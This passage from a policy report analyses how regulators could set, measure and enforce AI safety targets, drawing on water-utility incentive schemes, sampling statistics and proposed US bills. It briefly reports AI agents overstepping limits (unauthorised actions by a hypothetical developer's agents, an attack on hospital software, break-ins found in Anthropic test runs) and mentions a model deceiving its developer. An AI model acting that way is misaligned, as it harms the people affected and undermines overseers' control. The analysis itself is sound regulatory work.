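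A relative target also sets no minimum level of safety. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that let the companies judge their safeguards against competitors' practices. Under Anthropic's clause, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer had equally dangerous models without equivalent protection, because its own models would then add little risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which proposes limits on the probability of harm, warns that if each company counts its competitors' expected systems as part of the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

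Peers are more useful as evidence of what is possible. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would score 54%. These scores rate written promises and involve considerable judgement, but a regulator could compare developers' measured results in the same way. If one developer keeps unauthorised actions at 3 per million, its competitors can't easily claim that 5 per million is unachievable.

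### A standard that lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes how an absolute target set too low could do harm if it applies to the wrong firms. In the paper's model, a general-purpose developer builds an AI system and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist then adapts the system for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, the two companies share the revenue, and each further improvement in safety costs more than the last.

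In the simplest worked case, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each of the two companies pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, if they share the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 and the product's safety reaches 0.50. Each company receives 0.25, spends about 0.06 and keeps about 0.19.

Now suppose that a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver safety of at least 0.49. The developer can stop investing, because the specialist will still find it barely worthwhile to bring the product up to 0.49 alone. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's profit falls to almost nothing. A lower floor can reduce safety further. With these numbers, a floor of 0.38 reduces it to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the two companies share revenue in this version of the game, some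 floor below the unregulated level will reduce safety.

Setting safety floors for both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.50 and the specialist must bring the product to 1.00, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have liked to invest more from the start, but neither could trust the other to do its part.

This theory has no data behind it. It treats safety as a single number that everybody can observe, and it assumes that customers pay for safety and that firms always comply. But the mechanism is plausible. If a government regulated only the hospitals and banks that use AI, and required little more of them than they already did, developers could leave more of the safety work to their customers. The American state laws on frontier AI apply to the developers themselves, so they don't create this problem.

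### The errors of a pass mark

Suppose a model has to refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests, and the regulator tests it on 500 of them. The model passes if it wrongly answers no more than 25. These 500 are a sample of the dangerous requests people might make, so the score will differ somewhat from the true rate. A model whose true refusal rate is 94% will wrongly answer 30 requests on average, but about 20% of the time it will answer 25 or fewer and pass. A model with a true rate of 96% meets the target but will fail the test about 11% of the time.

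The table gives the chance of passing at a 95% pass mark, if every question is an independent trial.

| True refusal rate | One test of 500 questions | Best of five tests of 500 | One test of 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 4% | 20% | Under 0.1% |
| 94% | 20% | 67% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 55% | 98% | 52% |
| 96% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The easiest way for a developer to exploit these errors is to retake the test. A 94% model has an 80% chance of failing any one test, but only a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power) of failing five in a row. A developer that can take five tests and report only the best result will therefore pass about two times in three without changing the model. To prevent this, the regulator needs to know about every attempt and should pool the results instead of accepting the best one.

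Asking more questions reduces both kinds of error. With a sample of 300 questions, the minimum in China's standard, a model whose true rate is 94% would pass more than a quarter of the time.

A stricter pass mark, by contrast, passes fewer unsafe models only by failing more safe ones. Suppose the target is a true rate of at least 95%, and the regulator demands a score of 97% on 500 questions. A model with a true rate of 94% would pass less than 1% of the time, but a model with a true rate of 96%, which meets the target, would fail about 85% of the time. Choosing the mark therefore means deciding who gets the benefit of the doubt. If the developer has to prove with 95% confidence that its true rate is at least 95%, it needs a score of about 97%. If the regulator has to prove with the same confidence that the true rate is below 95%, the developer can pass with a score of about 93%. If a law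 requires "at least 95%" without saying who has to prove it, the courts will have to decide which mark applies.

### Rare failures

Many failures that matter are much rarer than 5%, and tests for these usually find none. If n independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5% when n times p is about 3, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure.

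A developer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, or about 47,000 trials if there is one failure. To show that a rate is below D's 5 per million, it would need 600,000 tasks without a failure, about 11 times as many as OpenAI simulated.

Firms also often fail zero-failure tests even when their models meet the standard. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the regulator's limit of 1 in 10,000, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, its failure rate would have to be almost 60 times lower than the limit. So it makes sense to measure rare failures in ordinary operation wherever possible, since D's agents already carry out 10 million tasks a month.

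Suppose those agents commit 62 unauthorised actions in one month, when D's commitment allows 50. If D's true rate were exactly 5 per million and its failures were independent, the monthly count would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events in a fixed period. The count would usually be within about 7 of 50, and would reach 62 or more between 5% and 6% of the time. A count of 62 is therefore suspicious, but it doesn't prove that D's true rate is too high. If a regulator treated every monthly count of 62 or more as a breach, it would wrongly accuse D in about half of all years even if D were exactly on target, because it would run the test twelve times a year.

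Longer periods make it much easier to rule out chance. Three months that average 62 give 186 events against 150 expected, and a total that high would occur by chance only about once in 400 times. Chance could not plausibly explain a whole year at that level. Waiting exposes people to the worse product for longer, but monthly tests often miss moderate deterioration. If the regulator acted only on 63 or more events, to keep false alarms below 5%, and D's true rate rose by a fifth to 60 a month, it would have only about a 37% chance of noticing in any given month. Partly for this reason, utility regulators often leave a dead band around the target in which no money changes hands.

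### Failures that come in clusters

All these calculations assume that failures are independent, but AI failures often share a cause. If D releases a faulty update, or somebody circulates a prompt that tricks its agents, the same unauthorised action may occur in dozens of tasks within hours.

Suppose D's failures always come in groups of five, with ten groups expected per month. The expected total is still 50, but reaching 62 now takes 13 groups when 10 are expected. This happens about 21% of the time, so the month that looked suspicious is now quite ordinary. D would have an incentive to argue that its failures are clustered, so the regulator should estimate the clustering from past data before any dispute arises.

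Clustering weakens tests in the same way. If a bank of 500 questions consists of 100 ideas with five wordings each, and the model treats all wordings of an idea alike, the test effectively has 100 questions. A model with a true score of 94% would then pass 44% of the time instead of 20%. Likewise, 30,000 failure-free trials that repeat 300 scenarios a hundred times each fall far short of showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

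### Which rules can a sample enforce?

Any finite test lets some unsafe models through, so a developer that knows its model is unsafe may still submit it. A regulator can discourage this by making the attempt expensive. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) worked out when such a scheme can make every compliant firm, and no other, want to enter the market. In their set-up, a firm pays a fee to enter, and its test results then determine how much it may earn, up to a cap. A non-compliant firm stays out if it expects to earn no more than the fee.

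For a simple pass-or-fail test, this means the chance of a false pass must not exceed the fee divided by the maximum revenue. One of their simulations had a fee of 15 and a revenue cap of 250, which allows a false-pass rate of 6%. The 94% model above passes a 500-question test 20% of the time, so to deter its developer, the fee would have to be a fifth of the revenue at stake, or $200 million for a product that earns $1 billion. A regulator is unlikely to charge that much for a test, so it would need a longer test or a large penalty for firms it catches later.

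Their main theorem is that a requirement allows perfect separation if and only if every random mixture of non-compliant behaviours is itself non-compliant. (Mathematically, the set of non-compliant distributions of test results must be closed and convex.) A minimum average score of 95% meets this condition, because a mixture of two models that both score below 95% also scores below 95%.

When a safety target is a checklist of several requirements, a fee usually can't keep out every model that fails while admitting every model that passes. Suppose a model has to refuse 95% of dangerous requests and answer 95% of harmless ones. Model A refuses 99% of the dangerous requests but answers only 92% of the harmless ones, and Model B refuses 92% and answers 99%, so both fail. But if the developer sends each request to A or B at random with equal probability, the mixture scores 95.5% on both requirements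 and passes, although neither model has improved. Adjusting the fee doesn't help, because under any scheme of this kind the mixture's expected revenue is the average of what A and B would earn. If the mixture covers the fee, at least one of the failing models does too, so the regulator can only keep both out by also excluding the mixture, which meets the requirements.

Singh and colleagues suggest replacing such requirements with weighted averages. A separate limit for D's severe actions would create a checklist of two items. The regulator could instead count each severe action as 100 ordinary ones. D's month of 40 wrongly opened files and one attack on hospital software would then score 140 against a limit of 50. A weighted score has the disadvantage of letting a firm offset more failures of one kind with fewer of another, but with a weight of 100, a single severe action exceeds the limit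 by itself.

The theorem rules out only a perfect result, and a checklist with large samples may still sort most firms correctly. The theorem also assumes that firms know how safe their models are and act on expected profit. The first assumption is doubtful for frontier developers. Anthropic, for example, found its models' three break-ins only when it reviewed old test runs.

### Tolerating a probability of catastrophe

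None of these methods work for catastrophes, because no regulator can wait for enough of them to measure their rate. A developer whose risk of causing one is 1 in 1,000 per year has a 99% chance of going ten years without one, and a developer whose risk is 1 in 100 per year still has a 90% chance. A regulator that initially thought these two risk levels equally likely would, after ten years without a catastrophe, put the probability of the lower one at 52%. By the rule of three, showing that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 per year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

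The alternative is to estimate the probability from a model of how accidents happen and set a limit on the estimate. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries use two limits like these, and a firm whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

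The American nuclear safety goals show how regulators arrive at such numbers and what they do with them. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025 by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts how an advisory committee pressed for numerical goals after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The committee compared nuclear power with coal, estimating that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt hours. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and ideally fewer than 2.

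The NRC's final policy, adopted in 1986, instead said that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying promptly in an accident, and set the same limit for cancer deaths in the surrounding population. Such small additions are practically impossible to observe, so the NRC also set targets for how often certain events should happen at the reactor itself. It proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, and later adopted a benchmark of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core. To demonstrate from experience that it met even the core-damage benchmark, a country with 100 reactors would need 300 years without core damage.

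The NRC nevertheless chose not to enforce these numbers against individual plants, deciding in 1990 that the estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. It used the goals to judge whether its ordinary rules were strict enough for reactors in general. The NRC notes that the goals also influenced its guidelines for analysing whether existing plants need changes.

That caution seems justified. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, compared two Tennessee nuclear plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which have the same design and owner. The original calculations made an accident at Watts Bar about 13 times as likely as at Sequoyah, but recalculation reduced the ratio to two. If D's rewards had depended on such an estimate, D would have gained more by revising the calculations than by making its system safer.

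For AI, the models of risk are much less developed. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know what their systems can do while governments know more about who might use them in an attack. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also predicts that companies will produce artificially low estimates if a decision depends on them. One of its remedies is to split a scenario into steps and ask different assessors about each. A biological attack might have five steps: having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, formulating it and releasing it. Splitting the scenario makes it harder for one assessor to steer the result, but small disagreements about each step become a large disagreement about the whole. If the assessors give each step a 10% chance of success, the estimate for the whole attack is 1 in 100,000. If they say 20%, it is about 1 in 3,000, or 32 times higher, and nobody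 has the data to settle which is right.

Somebody also has to decide how much total risk to allow. If five developers were each allowed a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a catastrophe per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be almost 5%. A regulator that set a limit for the whole industry would have to divide it among the developers, and every new entrant would reduce the others' shares. As of December 2025, no developer had given a number for how much risk it considered acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm would be acceptable.

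*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* concludes that, until the estimates improve, such limits should inform decisions but not determine them. They would mainly help decide which capabilities call for additional safeguards. In D's case, the regulator might use a risk model to choose the weight of 100 for severe actions, or to lower D's limit from 5 to 2 per million once its agents can break into well-defended systems. The regulator would then reward or penalise D only for the actions it counts.

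## Attaching money to performance

A regulator can work out how likely it is that Developer D's 62 unauthorised actions in a month were bad luck, but it must still decide how much D should pay for them. Water and energy regulators have long set financial penalties for missed targets by adjusting the price control, which limits a firm's prices or revenue. AI developers have no price control, so a regime for them would need a substitute.

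### How a price control works

The regulator estimates what an efficient company would have to spend and sets the first year's allowed revenue to cover it. In each later year, the allowed revenue rises by inflation minus an efficiency factor, which economists call X. If inflation is 3% and X is 1%, the hypothetical water company with a revenue of £200 million may collect £204 million the next year. To keep its profit constant in real terms, it has to cut its costs by about 1% a year in real terms.

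In the simplest version, the company keeps whatever it saves beyond that until the next review. If it finds a way to run its pumps for £5 million a year less from the second year of a five-year control, it gains £20 million by the end of the fifth year. The regulator then lowers the allowed revenue to match the new costs, and customers get the saving from then on.

The formula also rewards savings that make the service worse. Say the company can save £3 million a year by repairing fewer pipes, which adds 8 million litres a day to leakage. Under a revenue limit alone, its profit rises by £3 million, and much of the damage may only appear after the next review. With an incentive rate, the company also gains or loses money for each unit of difference between its performance and its commitment. At a rate of £500,000 per million litres a day, the extra leakage costs the company £4 million, so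 it does better to repair the pipes.

Besides a dead band, regulators usually add a cap, which limits the total reward, and a collar, which limits the total loss. Outside the dead band and within those limits, the performance adjustment is:

adjustment = incentive rate × (gap between result and commitment − dead band)

The table applies this to a commitment of 50 million litres a day, with a dead band of 2 million litres, a cap of £3 million and a collar of £4 million. All of these figures are invented.

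| Leakage (million litres a day) | Gap | Part of the gap that counts | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 4 better | 2 | £1 million reward |
| 49 | 1 better | 0 | None |
| 55 | 5 worse | 3 | £1.5 million penalty |
| 62 | 12 worse | 10 | £4 million penalty (£5 million without the collar) |

The cap keeps customers from paying for far more improvement than anyone wanted, and the collar limits penalties so that a bad year doesn't bankrupt a company that people still need for their water.

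### How Ofwat looked for the right rate

In theory, the incentive rate should equal what one more unit of improvement is worth to customers. If they value a reduction of a million litres at £500,000, a company facing that rate will make every reduction that costs less and none that costs more.

Ofwat, which regulates water companies in England and Wales, tried to find such values by asking customers. According to Ofwat's *PR24* (2023), each company had previously done its own research and proposed its own rates. The results for the same service varied widely between companies, and Ofwat could find no credible reason for the differences. In a meta-analysis, Metcalfe and Sen attributed much of the variation to how the survey questions were asked.

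For the 2025–2030 price control, Ofwat therefore led one survey for all companies. In one exercise, respondents chose which of two failures would affect their household more, such as a six-hour interruption without warning or a serious pollution incident in a river within five miles. In another, they chose between suffering a failure and receiving a stated amount of compensation, or not suffering the failure at all. The answers yielded money values for 26 kinds of incident.

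Converting these values into incentive rates was much harder. Customers had valued things they could picture, such as a hosepipe ban, but the company's commitment was about leakage. To convert one into the other, Ofwat needed to know how much a change in leakage alters the chance of a ban. It couldn't make such conversions for half of the commitments. Most of the rates it did calculate fell outside the range it expected, and some were implausibly high or low.

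Ofwat then switched to setting rates from the top down, by deciding how much of the shareholders' equity to put at risk and spreading that sum over a range of performance. For example, if a company has £1 billion of equity and the regulator puts 0.5% of it (£5 million) at risk over a range of 10 million litres, the rate is £500,000 per million litres. Ofwat put more equity at risk for the outcomes that customers cared about most, so the survey influenced the relative size of the rates. Their overall level depended on how much Ofwat wanted investors to gain or lose.

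An AI regulator would probably end up in the same place. Research for the Consumer Council for Water found that many customers took little interest even in the water sector, and some felt its decisions were too technical for them. Few people could say how much it is worth to them to stop an AI agent from opening a file without permission, and the link between such an action and eventual harm is less well documented than the link between leaks and hosepipe bans.

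### United Utilities in 2025–26

United Utilities, the water company for north-west England, has 25 performance commitments. Eight concern customer service, eleven the environment, three demand for water and three the health of its pipes and other assets. According to United Utilities' *Annual Performance Report 2025/26* (2026), it met or beat 47% of the commitments that had a first-year target. The money worked out as follows:

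£70.025 million in penalties − £40.993 million in rewards = £29.032 million net penalty

The £29 million is provisional until Ofwat reviews the company's figures and decides the final amount. Customers then receive the money through lower bills in 2027–28 rather than as a direct payment. By then, some customers who had the bad service will have moved away. A two-year delay is tolerable for pipes, but an AI developer might replace the model in question several times in that period.

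Netting also lets good results in one area offset bad results in another. The £41 million of rewards cancelled more than half of the penalties. Netting is reasonable if the incentive rates reflect what each outcome is worth. If they don't, a company can profit from doing well where improvement is cheap. An AI regulator might allow netting between similar failures, but it would probably not want a drop in rude chatbot answers to offset a rise in break-ins.

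As well as outcome payments, Ofwat uses "price control deliverables" for United Utilities, which are specific improvements, such as better treatment works, that customers fund through their bills (United Utilities, 2026). If United Utilities fails to deliver them, bills fall. Whether the outcome payments have improved service is disputed.

### What Developer D would pay

Suppose the penalty is $2 million for each event above the commitment. D committed to 50 unauthorised actions a month and had 62, so it would pay $24 million for the 12 extra. With a dead band of 10, the first 10 extra events carry no penalty, so D would pay $4 million for the remaining two.

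The dead band matters most if the scheme has penalties but no rewards. Even if D's true rate is 50 failures a month, random variation will put its monthly count above 50 almost half the time. Assuming that failures are independent, this variation alone would cost D an average of about $68 million a year without a dead band, and about $7 million with a dead band of 10. If the scheme also paid rewards at the same rate, the rewards and penalties due to chance would cancel out over time, and there would be less need for a dead band.

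But this protection also applies when D's agents really do get worse. If D's true rate rises to 60 a month, it will still pay nothing in slightly more than half of all months.

The scheme's treatment of the first event outside the band also matters. D pays only for events beyond the band's edge, so it pays $2 million for 61 events. If it had to pay for the whole gap once it left the band, the 61st event would raise its payment from nothing to $22 million, giving D a very strong reason to argue that one of the events wasn't unauthorised.

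A collar can remove the financial penalty for further severe actions. With the extra weight for severe actions, the month that included the attack on hospital software counts as 140 events, so D would owe $160 million even with the dead band. If a collar limits its monthly loss to $50 million, D saves $110 million, and a second attack in the same month adds nothing to what it owes. Limiting losses makes sense for a water company because its customers need it to keep operating. There is less reason to protect an AI developer whose customers have alternatives, so the regulator should exclude severe actions from any collar.

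### Effort moves to what is measured

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that an employer can do best by paying nothing for results, even when some results are easy to measure. In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured result. The worker cares about the total amount of effort, but not how it is divided between the tasks.

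A worker who moves an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one then earns a bonus for no extra effort, so the worker will move every hour, however small the bonus is. An employer who needs both tasks done does best to pay no bonus, because a worker on a fixed wage has no reason to neglect either task and may as well divide the hours as the employer asks. The model assumes that people do some work without a bonus. A standard example is a school that pays teachers by test scores and gets less teaching of anything the test leaves out.

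D might have 60 people working to prevent unauthorised actions and 40 looking for dangers that nobody can yet count, such as a model deceiving its developer. If moving one person from the second team to the first prevents six unauthorised actions a year, D saves $12 million a year. D will keep moving people until another move would prevent too few actions to be worthwhile, and by then the second team may be very small.

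This example probably exaggerates the problem, since D can hire more people, while a teacher can't add hours to the day. But experienced safety researchers are scarce, and so is computing power for tests. Work on one task may also help with another. If better monitoring of agents' logs catches both unauthorised actions and deception, a payment for reducing the first will encourage work on the second.

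Where the tasks do compete, the regulator could lower the incentive rate, although developers would then put less effort into preventing unauthorised actions too. It could also measure more of what matters, as Ofwat does with its commitments on asset health, which cover failures that customers don't notice directly. For dangers that nobody can measure, it could require a minimum amount of testing or staff. These dangers are a good reason to keep process rules alongside outcome targets, and the case for such rules gets stronger as the incentive rate rises.

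### No tariff to adjust

Applying a price control to an AI developer could make people less safe. If a regulator penalised D by ordering it to cut its prices, as Ofwat does with a water company, customers would leave safer competitors for D, and D's agents would carry out more tasks. Permission to charge more would be worthless as a reward, because D may already charge what it likes and loses customers if it charges too much. The regulator would also struggle to choose X, because nobody can say what an efficient developer should spend over five years when its products may change completely in one.

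If customers paid more for safer models, competition might push developers to invest in safety without a regulator. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this possibility with a theoretical model of one AI developer and several competing firms that build on its AI, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The developer first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money. More training makes accidents rarer, but each further reduction needs more data than the last.

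Tsoy finds that the firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. The developer may invest too little, because its training benefits every firm but it has to bargain for a share of that benefit. For instance, if a safety improvement costs $8 million and saves customers $12 million, but the developer can recover only $6 million of that in higher fees, it won't make the improvement.

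In this model, minimum safety standards raise investment, in contrast to the backfiring effect that Laufer and colleagues found. But strict standards also reduce profits and might drive the developer out of the market. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, for which the market works even less well because most victims would never have bought anything from the developer. For example, a hospital attacked by another company's AI agent can't take its business away from the agent's developer if it was never a customer.

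### Should the state treat AI as a public utility?

If AI developers became public utilities, the state could in principle set and adjust their tariffs. A recent American proposal, still a framework rather than a bill, would treat them partly as utilities. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Representative Jayapal would require AI companies to obtain a public charter and renew it every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need congressional approval to operate. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release.

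Despite the word "public", it is modeled on national banks rather than water utilities. The conditions that Broadband Breakfast describes determine who may operate, and under what ownership and oversight, but not what they may charge. Leaving prices uncontrolled seems sensible. States usually control a utility's prices because a second set of pipes would be wasteful and a single supplier could overcharge. Training a frontier model is also enormously expensive, but several companies do it, and customers can switch between them fairly easily. Overcharging is not the main worry either, and a price control would be costly and do nothing for safety unless somebody added performance incentives.

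The case for treating AI developers as utilities would be stronger if the market shrank to one or two suppliers that hospitals and governments couldn't do without. Until then, the useful part of the idea is that the company holds something valuable that the state can withdraw. But a decision made every ten years is far too infrequent to respond to a monthly rate of unauthorised actions. The charter fees, which would fund the new authority, could respond much faster if they depended on each company's record.

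### Six substitutes for a tariff

Any substitute has to deal with the fact that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose D has $10 billion in assets and is considering a release with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but D's expected loss is at most $100 million, because the most it can lose is $10 billion. D will want to go ahead if it expects to earn $200 million, even if the courts work perfectly.

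| Instrument | Who sets the price | Who bears the loss | If damage exceeds the developer's assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Legislature sets the maximum; a regulator or court sets the amount | Developer | The state can't collect the rest, and a fine doesn't compensate victims |
| Levy that varies with performance | Regulator | Developers with bad records | Victims bear the excess, unless the levy has built up a fund |
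| Forfeitable bond | Regulator | Developer, or whoever guarantees the bond | The bond is available, but victims bear the excess |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, for at least the cover that the law requires | Insurer, up to the policy limit | The policy pays up to its limit; victims or the state bear the rest |
| Liability shield | Courts, indirectly, through the damages it avoids | Victims | The shield adds little, as the developer couldn't have paid anyway |
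| Permission to deploy | Regulator, through the length and scope of a ban | Developer and waiting customers | It can prevent the damage but doesn't pay for it |

A levy comes closest to a utility's performance adjustment. It can also fund rewards without public money, if developers with above-average failure rates pay those with below-average rates. If four developers have 120 million tasks a year each and rates of 3, 4, 5 and 8 unauthorised actions per million, the average rate is 5. At $2 million for each event above or below the average, the worst developer pays $720 million, the best receives $480 million, the second-best receives $240 million, and the one at the average pays nothing. This scheme has the weaknesses of all peer comparison among a handful of firms, but it gives each firm a reason to improve. Current proposals don't allow for it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER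 Act* (2026) would charge large developers a registration fee, but only to offset the cost of administering the register.

With a bond, the developer deposits the money before it releases a model and gets it back if nothing goes wrong. The state then doesn't have to pursue a company that is bankrupt or has moved its assets abroad. American coal-mining companies post such bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land. But a bond large enough to matter for AI is expensive. If D deposits $5 billion and earns 5 percentage points less on it than it would have by investing it elsewhere, the bond costs D $250 million a year even if its agents never misbehave. A new competitor might be unable to afford this even if D can.

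Insurance turns a distant risk into a yearly bill. If an insurer thinks D has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $5 billion of damage, the premium has to be at least $5 million. At 1 in 100 it has to be at least $50 million, so D has a reason to convince the insurer that it is careful. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* prefers compulsory liability insurance to licensed verifiers that developers select and pay, because insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated the risk.

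This is an advantage, but insurers have no more data on catastrophes than anybody else, so they might charge every developer a similar high premium, which would do little to reward safety. An insurer with a policy limit of $5 billion also has no financial reason to distinguish a $5 billion accident from a $500 billion one. Insurance only covers damage for which D is legally liable, so it can't fix weak liability law. A government could provide cover above the limit, but it would then be subsidising the risk unless it charged for that cover.

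A liability shield rewards developers that meet a standard by protecting them from lawsuits, and it is worth as much as the damages they would otherwise expect to pay. AI Frontiers describes two versions. California's SB 813, as its backers designed it, would let developers earn a shield by meeting the standards of a private organisation that the state attorney general has accredited. In a Connecticut pilot scheme, certification would help companies in court without fully protecting them.

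Victims pay for this reward. If D expects to pay $200 million a year in damages and a certificate removes 80% of this, the certificate saves D $160 million a year, and the people its agents harm receive that much less. D also has less reason to worry about dangers the certificate doesn't cover. A partial shield like Connecticut's is therefore safer than a full one, particularly if the verifier depends on the developer for its fees.

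The U.S. House of Representatives bill instead protects the verifiers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few firms might be willing to assess frontier models. But a verifier that misjudged D would risk mainly its licence, whereas an insurer would lose money.

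Permission to deploy is the only one of these instruments that can stop the damage instead of charging for it, but withholding it delays new models. If a new model would earn D $2 billion a year, a 90-day ban costs D about $500 million. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use powerful new models to build their successors. He also proposed safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance further. A regulator could shorten the wait for developers with good records, which would be a valuable reward and cost the state nothing.

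American proposals differ in who has to prove what. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a narrower power, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also want a power to block unsafe models, along with a duty of care for AI companies. Jayapal's framework would instead require the developer to demonstrate that a high-risk system is safe.

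An emergency power wouldn't help with ordinary failures, such as D's agents committing 80 unauthorised actions a month instead of 50, because these aren't imminent catastrophes. But an order under the House bill can restrict particular users, purposes or channels and leave the rest alone, and that feature is worth copying. A regulator with a similar power over missed targets could limit D to 5 million tasks a month until its rate of unauthorised actions fell below 5 per million. This would cost D revenue, as a lower tariff does a water company, and would roughly halve the number of unauthorised actions in the meantime.

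### How large a fine has to be

Legislators have mostly chosen fines. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model three months early, before finishing the required safety tests, and has a 1 in 4 chance of being caught. Its expected fine is a quarter of the actual fine, so only a fine above $2 billion would deter it. In general, the fine has to exceed the gain divided by the probability of detection.

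Better detection is a substitute for larger fines. If the chance of detection rises to 1 in 2, a fine of just over $1 billion is enough. Better detection also helps deter firms that can't pay a large fine. A developer with only $1.5 billion to lose would ignore a $2 billion fine at a 1 in 4 chance of detection, since its expected loss is just $375 million. To deter it, the authorities would have to catch more than one offender in three. These calculations hold only if the authorities collect the fines.

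The EU AI Act allows regulators to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. If D's turnover is $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million. That is more than D gains by releasing early, but with a 1 in 4 chance of being fined, the expected fine is only $150 million. The table shows what would bring the maximum penalty to $2 billion under this and several American laws and bills.

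| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | What it would take to reach $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover | Turnover of about $67 billion |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 2,000 violations |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | About 670 violations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), most duties | $1 million per violation per day | One violation lasting about five and a half years |
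| FRONTIER Act (bill), emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day | 200 days of defiance |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill), most duties | $2 million per day | 1,000 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill), emergency orders | $20 million per day | 100 days of defiance |

The figures for the AI Kill Switch Act come from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems slowed or shut down. Its penalties are the highest of the American ones, but it covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 apparently would not have counted, because it started inside a test with an unreleased OpenAI model.

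The House bill's penalties accrue daily, which makes it much stricter than California's law. A single violation that lasted a year could cost D $365 million, or 1.8% of its turnover. Both the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could enforce the penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two sponsors. But the penalties don't deter an early release. Ninety days at $1 million a day is $90 million, so D would still come out $410 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught, unless the authorities found several violations at once.

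The penalties for defying an emergency order look much more adequate. An early release that earns $500 million in 90 days earns about $5.6 million a day, so a penalty of $10 million a day would make D lose money from the first day. It is also hard to keep selling a banned product unnoticed. Anyone who wilfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years, which matters to managers even if the company has no money left.

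None of these American penalties depends on how badly a developer misses a safety target. If D wrote its limit of 5 per million into its safety framework, a court applying the House bill might treat a bad month as 30 days of violation and fine D up to $30 million. That is close to the $24 million D would owe under the incentive scheme without a dead band, but the maximum fine would be the same for 620 unauthorised actions as for 62. Under the incentive scheme, 620 unauthorised actions would cost D more than $1.1 billion, even with the dead band.

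The bill does contain a standard for results. Verifiers judge whether the largest developers reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. But the fines in that part of the bill are for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file reports. A developer that receives a bad assessment has to respond in writing, but the bill sets no fine for leaving the problem unsolved. This may change, as *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking the bill.

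## Writing performance contracts

The heaviest penalties proposed in the United States are in bills that Congress hasn't passed. A government that doesn't want to wait can write safety targets into a performance contract, an agreement that sets out a provider's targets, how they are measured, the rewards and penalties, and the grounds for termination. Governments have long signed such contracts with private utilities and state enterprises, but many achieved little, for reasons that could also apply to contracts with AI developers.

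### When to use a contract

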